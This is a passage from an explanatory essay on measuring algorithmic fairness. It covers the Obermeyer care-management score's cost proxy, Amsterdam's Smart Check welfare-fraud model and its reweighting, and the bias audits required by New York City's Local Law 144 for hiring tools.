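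Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for, which may be why it gets less attention than accuracy. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education about how they chose targets. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, but participants were often willing to accept less validity to keep a model simple or cheap. One set out to predict heart complications of diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to kidney complications because they were more closely related to the available data. That project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant said a model for use in clinics would have needed more care. Fifteen interviews can't show how common such choices are, but they suggest how a team could end up with a convenient target without anyone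 intending harm.

### Finding the fault and repairing it

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had a second measure of health, taken from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, and because they knew that people with the same illness do not all get the same care. The company that made the score could also have found it with its own data. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on its records of 3.7 million insured patients and got the same result.

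Doctors' reviews did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors could see each patient's records, but it is hard to compare thousands of patients when reviewing them one at a time.

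This case is also a success for fairness metrics. The decisive test was a standard one that compared calibration between races, using health instead of spending as the outcome. The same kind of measurement then helped to find a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the patients each model ranked in the top 3%. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

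| Model trained to predict | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only modestly in how well they find each outcome, but the Black share of selected patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The table also weakens the best defence of the original target, which is that these programmes exist partly to save money. They save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care. Predicting avoidable costs would therefore have suited that aim better than predicting total costs, and would also have selected more Black patients.

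The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost. In the company's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same original scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. A reduction this large without a new learning method is strong evidence that the choice of target was the main problem, although some improvement was expected because the new target included health. The 2019 paper describes a wider rollout only as a goal.

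What the metrics could not do was choose the outcome to test against. Somebody had to suspect spending first.

### Tools for choosing a target

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term performance-invariant bias for cases in which a model is equally accurate for two groups but its target means different things in each. Its method is meant to make finding such cases less dependent on luck. It estimates, separately for each race, how many examples a small neural network needs to learn what patients with a given label look like. If the estimates differ, the label may apply to different kinds of people in each group.

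They applied this to the care-management case, using the records of only 1,024 patients. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for the two races differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. Such a difference is a warning sign that analysts can find with little data, before they train the final model. But the method only compares labels that somebody has supplied, and a label that is equally wrong for both groups could pass.

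Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that needs no record of the true target. It checks whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome better than one it should not predict, such as race. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race.

The health score would probably have passed a test with race as the forbidden outcome, because Black and white patients had similar average scores (the 52nd and 50th percentiles), so the score revealed little about race. An analyst could make cost the forbidden outcome instead, but only if they already suspected cost and had some measure of health to compare it with.

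Analysts increasingly hand part of this work to language models. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Their own experiment concerns a related mistake. If a care programme works, the people in it cost less than they would have without it, so a model trained on their records underestimates how much help such patients need. The right target is the expected cost without the programme, written E[Y(0) | X], where X is what the records contain about the patient. The records can be used directly to estimate only E[Y | X], the expected cost under whatever decisions the hospital made. One remedy is to train only on patients outside the programme, which works if X includes everything that influenced both enrolment and cost.

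Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for such predictions, using a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. Without a hint, none of the 180 responses from the older models used a suitable method, and only 3 of 150 from the newer ones did. In another 60 responses, the newer models mentioned the problem but did not account for it in their code. When the prompt included a plain-language explanation of how the programme affects costs, the newer models used a suitable method 99% of the time and the older ones 57%.

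Fewer than 1% of the patients in these data were in the programme, so the mistake would have changed the predictions very little. It matters more where intervention is common, as in child protection. The study used cost as the outcome throughout, so it did not test whether a language model would object to cost as a stand-in for health. Zhang and Coston note that using cost this way is a problem with no comparably simple fix.

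### When no better target exists

Even the improved health target has weaknesses. Medical records include a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the ways in which medical data can disadvantage groups with poor access to care. If Black patients are underdiagnosed, the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions understates the real difference, and a model trained on diagnoses will repeat part of the original error. Laboratory results and vital signs depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, whose blood-oxygen readings have been systematically biased by race because of differences in skin.

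The hospital wanted to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, and it also assumed that these were the sickest. But an extra nurse may be unable to help some very sick patients and might greatly help others who have fewer conditions. Finding out whom the programme helps most would require evidence of its effects on different patients, which records of illness don't contain.

Sometimes a good measure exists for only a few people. Someone Guerdan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform helped weak readers, but had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The interviewee's team estimated reading ability from how pupils handled an early lesson, and checked the estimates against the test scores it did have. This seems sensible if the pupils with scores resemble the rest.

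In medicine, researchers often know the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test, so a model can look accurate on those patients and fail on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem in the prediction of acute heart disease from electrocardiograms. Fraud offices have a similar problem, and there an investigator's judgement may also decide what counts as fraud.

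Another interviewee had built a model to find people at risk of coeliac disease among all the patients of a general clinic. It predicted test results well, but only patients who had already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The team considered several workarounds, found none feasible, and abandoned the project.

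## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Like the clinic in the coeliac project, a welfare office learns the truth only about the people it examines. Amsterdam used records from such examinations to build Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city worked hard to make the model fair, whereas Rotterdam told reporters that it had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Smart Check passed the fairness test that Amsterdam's officials chose, but showed the opposite bias when they tried it on live applications.

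Most of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam gave the reporters its code and several versions of the model. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

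### What the city built

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and pass doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Applicants may also wait longer for money they need. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy.

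Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening of welfare applications. The city wanted it to send fewer people to investigators, find a higher share of faulty applications among them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection, since the city reclaims benefits that it should not have paid. Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a recent scandal in which the national government, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

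The model computed a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, ethnic background and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as proxies for such attributes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. Applications scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

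A flag led to human review, not automatic rejection. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes three steps: one enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone in the income department made the decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

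The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The two figures measure different things, but they show that the training data came from people whom somebody had already found suspicious, even though the model was going to screen everyone.

The city admitted that labelling the training data involved subjective interpretation, so the model was learning partly from investigators' opinions. The city also consulted an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, whose director, Sennay Ghebreab, warned that historical data would bring in historical biases. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn to associate that group with fraud.

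### Four measures of one model

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the original model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality. The table below reconstructs those results for 1,000 applicants in each group, with rounding. An application is "sound" if it did not warrant investigation.

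| | Non-Dutch (1,000) | Dutch (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation-worthy | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, sound | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, investigation-worthy | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, sound | 226 | 393 |

The same results give four answers to the question of how the model treated non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
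| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone with a sound application | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |

A defender of the model could point out that its flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch people, but a non-Dutch applicant with a sound application could object that the model was 70% more likely to flag her than a Dutch applicant whose application was also sound. This repeats the COMPAS dispute, with a third option that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had used.

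Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials wanted the harm of unwarranted investigations to fall equally on each group. They rejected the false discovery rate because it measures how efficient the model's flags are, not the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

That reasoning fits a system whose mistakes harm poor people, but the measure divides the number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, including those whose applications were faulty. In these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applications warranted investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the wrongly flagged share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, a non-Dutch person with a sound application would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person with a sound application.

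The first results showed bias even on the measure the city had chosen. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team then tested its own caseworkers in the same way. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly investigating Dutch applicants and women more often.

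The opposite patterns may have arisen because caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker evidence. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would have learned to rate applications like theirs as low risk. The base rates of 47% and 60% are consistent with this explanation, but it is still a guess.

### Reweighting the training data

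To reduce the bias, the team reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. The usual formula compares how many cases of each kind the data contain with how many they would contain if group and label were unrelated:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a city has records of 200 past investigations, 150 of Western applicants and 50 of non-Western applicants. Investigators found 40% of the Western cases and 80% of the non-Western cases worth investigating, making up half of all cases.

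| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 75 | 1.25 |
| Western, sound | 90 | 75 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Non-Western, sound | 10 | 25 | 2.50 |

With these weights, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy. A feature that predicted the label only because it correlated with nationality no longer predicts it, so the model is less likely to use it. Amsterdam adjusted its four weights in the same directions, without changing any labels or removing any cases.

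The ten non-Western people with sound applications now count as 25, so what the model learns about sound applications from non-Western people depends heavily on ten files. The method also treats the difference between 40% and 80% as an error to remove. This corrects the data if investigators were harsher on non-Western applicants, but if the difference was real, the model learns something false.

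*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback in simulated data, where every true outcome is known. In one simulation, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the outcome, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of cases missed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, where the share rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that checked only accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the increase in missed minority cases.

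Reweighting shifts a small group's predicted risk more than a large group's because it pulls both towards the overall average, which is already closer to the large group's. In the invented example, the Western rate rises by 10 points and the non-Western rate falls by 30.

In medicine, a missed case harms the patient, but in a fraud check it spares someone an investigation. The harm in Amsterdam would therefore fall on the group with the lower recorded rate, because the model would flag more of its members. When the minority had the lower rate in the simulations, reweighting raised the share of the minority flagged from 4.7% to 6.4%. Ionescu and colleagues included each person's group as a model input, and they caution that the effects may differ when a model has only proxies for group membership, as Smart Check did.

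Reweighting worked by the city's own measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

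The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but that slightly overstates the impossibility results, which don't imply that narrowing one gap must always widen another.

Full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants before reweighting, and the gap grew afterwards. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis never looked at whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed. Measuring parity between nationalities could not have revealed the problem. It is surprising that the analysis left out parenthood, since Amsterdam had once used the Fraud Scorecard, which counted it as a risk factor.

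### The live pilot

Accounts of the pilot differ on when it began. The Pulitzer Center story gives March 2023 as the planned start, the Algorithm Register and the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, give April, and Lighthouse Reports gives June. They also differ on whether a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model or the model replaced that review completely. A small trial with parallel review in the spring, followed by full use from June, would explain most of these differences, but this is a guess.

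Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations, and its investigations were hardly more likely to find a real problem than the caseworkers' were. The biases had reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

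The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis could not determine whether the model discriminated. It is hard to see how false positives could have fallen if investigations rose and found problems at about the same rate, unless the two analyses used different baselines. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its analysis is easier to check, but its figures have weaknesses too. When city staff reran the analysis, they could not recreate their original split between training and test data, and their results for the reweighted model did not quite match the city's earlier bias report.

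Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the pilot to autumn 2024, which is inconsistent with the council's April endorsement.) The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

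### What might explain the reversal

The training data clearly differed from the live applications, and reweighting changed the model's errors, but it is much less certain how these facts produced the pilot's results.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold of 0.56 was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose half the training cases were investigation-worthy but only 7% of live applications were, and that investigation-worthy and other applications each looked the same in live use as in training. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower base rate gives odds of 0.096, so an applicant who just crossed the threshold would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The real share of investigation-worthy applications is unknown, so this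 figure is only an illustration. Raising the threshold would have been a simple way to reduce the number of flags, but it would not obviously have stopped the model from flagging the wrong people.

Changing base rates can also upset a fairness metric without any change to the model. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when the outcome becomes more or less common in each group, while people with a given outcome and group go on looking the same to the model. They prove that equalized odds then carries over to the new setting, because true and false positive rates stay fixed. Selection rates don't stay fixed, since

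selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and p, the base rate, has changed. Predictive values drift as well.

Amsterdam's chosen measure has the same weakness. The false positive share is the second term of that formula, (1 − p) × FPR. If reweighting had equalised this share at 15%, with the earlier test's base rates of 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, the false positive rates would be 37.5% (15/40) and 28.3% (15/53). If the model were then used where 93% of applications in both groups are sound, the same false positive rates would give unequal shares of 34.9% for non-Dutch applicants and 26.3% for Dutch ones.

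But this drift would have brought back the bias *against* non-Dutch applicants, whereas the pilot found more wrongful flags among Dutch ones. A change in base rates therefore doesn't explain the reversal by itself. The assumption behind the theorem probably failed as well. Smart Check had trained only on applicants whom caseworkers had found suspicious, and the blameless people among them likely looked different on paper from ordinary blameless applicants. If that difference varied with nationality, the live errors could have fallen more heavily on either group.

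Reweighting is not a sufficient explanation either. It can overshoot. In one of Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, a decision tree with almost no gap between groups acquired a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. But Amsterdam checked its reweighted model and found the gap nearly closed. The reversal by sex is even harder to attribute to the weights, because the city had not used sex to set them and men still bore more of the wrongful flags after reweighting. Unless the change was due to chance, something about the live applications, or how staff judged them, must have been different.

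With only 1,600 applications, the difference in wrongful flags between women and men could be due to chance. Suppose half the applications came from women and half from men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The city's evaluators may have been right to call their bias analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive result would not have justified continuing to use the model on real applicants.

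### The people who wanted it stopped

Amsterdam's data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates. The team first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021.

In March 2022 the Council advised the city to end the project. Its main complaint was that the whole scheme was disproportionate, because the city would process everyone's personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also called the use of year of birth, then one of the variables, discriminatory, and objected to the lack of democratic control over what the city did with citizens' data.

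The rarity of fraud supports the Council's position. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. Even a model that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would direct investigators to about 49 people who had committed no fraud. Officials could have replied that Smart Check looked for significant mistakes of any kind, which are more common than fraud, and that caseworkers already reading every application faced the same problem. The fair comparison was therefore with the existing system, and the case for the model depended on it reducing needless investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, it did not do so in the pilot.

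The team removed age and some other variables in response to the Council. openresearch.amsterdam presents this as citizen participation playing a crucial role. The changes improved the model, but the Council had asked the city not to have a model at all, and the city treated that as feedback on the design. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing Council member, said of Smart Check: "Everyone was against it." De Koning doubted that the Council could ever have agreed, given its members' fear of another scandal. Elected politicians had even less influence. City councillors learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking for their approval.

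Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, came to a similar conclusion. In a letter to officials, he wrote that reweighting by nationality could leave women with a migration background worse off even if migrants as a whole did better. Fixing that could then leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off, and so on. Each intersectional subgroup is smaller than the last, which makes the bias harder to detect.

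On a more basic level, De Zwart questioned whether a government may use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which he considers fundamentally unpredictable. This objection seems weaker against Smart Check than against pretrial risk scores, since Smart Check assessed applications that people had already submitted, and an investigator could check whether they were correct. He made a better case in his formal advice in November 2023, arguing that using the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. He also asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not claimed it, a question that no bias test would have prompted.

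### The caseworkers were biased too

When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that people spoke as if stopping were neutral. Stopping was a decision to return to a process with many of the faults de Zwart had described. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why algorithms should meet a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

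Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said the Council had always held that view, but she didn't think a model would fix this. She wanted the city to work instead on the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and official distrust. Henk Kroon, who assists claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that software would make errors harder to correct because officials could hide behind it. These points suggest why advocates might prefer a biased person, with whom an applicant can at least argue, to an equally biased program, but they don't answer Chen.

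An older argument in legal scholarship favours the developers. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is hard to prove a person has discriminated, because people lie about their reasons and often don't know them. An algorithm's code can be just as hard to interpret, but an investigator can test the algorithm without reading the code, by changing one fact about an applicant, running the program again and seeing whether the decision changes.

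Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that builds it from data. To create the second, designers must specify which outcome to predict, which features to use, and whose records to train on. An investigator can examine each choice and work out whether a gap between groups comes from one of them or from disadvantages that existed before anyone applied. This is possible only if the designers keep their training data and records and open them to inspection. They warn that without rules requiring this, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

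Smart Check is a good test of this argument because Amsterdam came unusually close to meeting the conditions. The argument holds up well in some ways. Reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them, and they found the growing gap for parents without anyone having to admit to it. The caseworkers' bias became known only because the city collected data on their decisions while building a replacement.

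The investigators could not determine why the bias reversed, even with the model, the code and the city's cooperation. Privacy law barred them from seeing individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce its own analysis. It seems that the algorithm made discrimination easier to detect, at least for groups that somebody thought to check, but that the causes of that discrimination remained difficult to identify.

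The 2019 article also argues, in line with the red-car example, that a model sometimes needs a protected attribute as an input to correct for biased records. In Amsterdam, only a model with nationality as an input could have learned directly whether caseworkers suspected Dutch people on weaker evidence. But after the childcare scandal, a Dutch city would be very unlikely to use nationality in a fraud score. The non-profit auditor Algorithm Audit accepts the profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions, including the exclusion of protected characteristics. Reweighting was something of a compromise, since it used nationality to train the model but not to score anyone.

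Hilde Weerts, whose work on Goodhart's law and fairness metrics came up in the COMPAS dispute, has since reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that they can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified, whom to compare with whom, or what happens to the people affected. She was torn over whether governments should abandon algorithmic fraud detection, as Amnesty International has urged. As an engineer, she thought careful work could succeed in some cases, but doing it properly costs so much that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

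Amsterdam has ruled out any further use of AI to evaluate welfare applicants, according to Bodaar. The city also promised a report on the biases of its human caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

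## New York City's hiring audits and the groups they leave out

New York City's law specifies which groups to compare, whereas Amsterdam's officials chose the groups themselves and overlooked parents. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes the law as the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial products.

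The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

### What an audit has to report

The law takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The city's examples use two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 sets of figures. The categories are broad. The federal form counts people of Middle Eastern origin as white, for instance, so an audit might show little sign that a tool rejected Arab applicants.

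New York City's hiring audits leave out age, disability, pregnancy, religion and sexual orientation, although it is illegal for employers in the city to discriminate on any of them. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues cite earlier research which found that industry lobbying helped keep the audit law focused on race and sex.

For each category, the auditor calculates the selection rate, which here is the share of applicants the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. The City of New York included a worked example in its rules, with these figures for race and ethnicity:

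| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

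White applicants have the highest rate, 412/797 = 51.7%. The rate for Black applicants is 170/390 = 43.6%, so their impact ratio is 43.6/51.7 = 0.84. (The Hispanic row appears to be a mistake. In the city's table of combinations, the tool selects only 172 of 395 Hispanic applicants, which would make the ratio 0.84 instead of 0.97.)

Under the four-fifths rule, the usual standard, federal agencies have generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb," though, and it is not the legal test for discrimination. It also ignores sample size. The gap between Black and white applicants in the table passes, yet chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. In the table of combinations, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.789, which fails. One more selection would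 have raised the ratio to 0.90.

An auditor may not have to report that failure as an impact ratio. The rules allow auditors to leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in this example means fewer than 52 people. Without the three smallest combinations, the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men, so no reported ratio falls below 0.8. The summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for each excluded category, so a reader could calculate the missing ratios.

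The calculations also omit anyone whose race or sex the employer doesn't know. The employer only has to publish the number of people omitted (250 in the example), and the city forbids estimating the missing labels. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all, Black applicants would have a higher selection rate than white applicants.

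When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. But few employers interview half of the people who apply. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, 50 people in each group score above the median, and 16 of the 20 highest scores belong to the first group. The audit's impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the interview rates are 16% for the first group and 4% for the second, a ratio of 0.25.

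The impact ratio is a relaxed form of statistical parity, so a tool that chose at random from a large pool would score well on it. The law sets no passing score. According to the city's guidance, employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What employers published

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report estimates that over 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

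Of the audits they found, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are roughly compatible. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did.

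In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this information for well over half of their applicants. Gerchick and colleagues applied the all-or-nothing method from the example with 250 unknown applicants and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

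The quality of the audits varied widely. More than half contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. When employers have too few real records, the rules allow test data, and some auditors used a random-number generator to produce it. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group.

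The study by Wright and colleagues suggests that most employers publish nothing. It found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The other employers may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, a situation the researchers call "null compliance", so the missing documents don't prove that they broke it. The researchers also suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits. A company's lawyers might well conclude that ignoring the law is safer than publishing an audit that could be used as evidence in a discrimination suit.

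Ignoring the audit requirement can bring fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day a tool is used without an audit counts separately, so a year of use could cost over half a million dollars. But Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the department had found one.

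The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, though the warning is about the department's work in general. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Fairness gerrymandering

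Even a complete and honest audit can miss serious harm. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Michael Kearns and three co-authors explain how a model can look fair to every group on a list while treating some combinations of those groups very unequally. Take 400 applicants, with 100 in each combination of two races and two sexes:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total selected |
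|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both race and sex, but 30/70, or 0.43, for Black women. New York's law would expose this gap because it requires figures for combinations of race and sex, which many simpler audits leave out.

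It would not expose the same pattern in an attribute it omits. A tool could select 80% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older ones, in every combination of race and sex, and all of the required ratios would still be 1.00 if each combination had the same mix of ages. One obvious remedy is to add a line for age, but the next tool would pass that test too:

| Age | Black men | Black women | White men | White women | Total |
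|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 100 of 200 |
| 40 and over | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 100 of 200 |
| All ages | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 200 of 400 |

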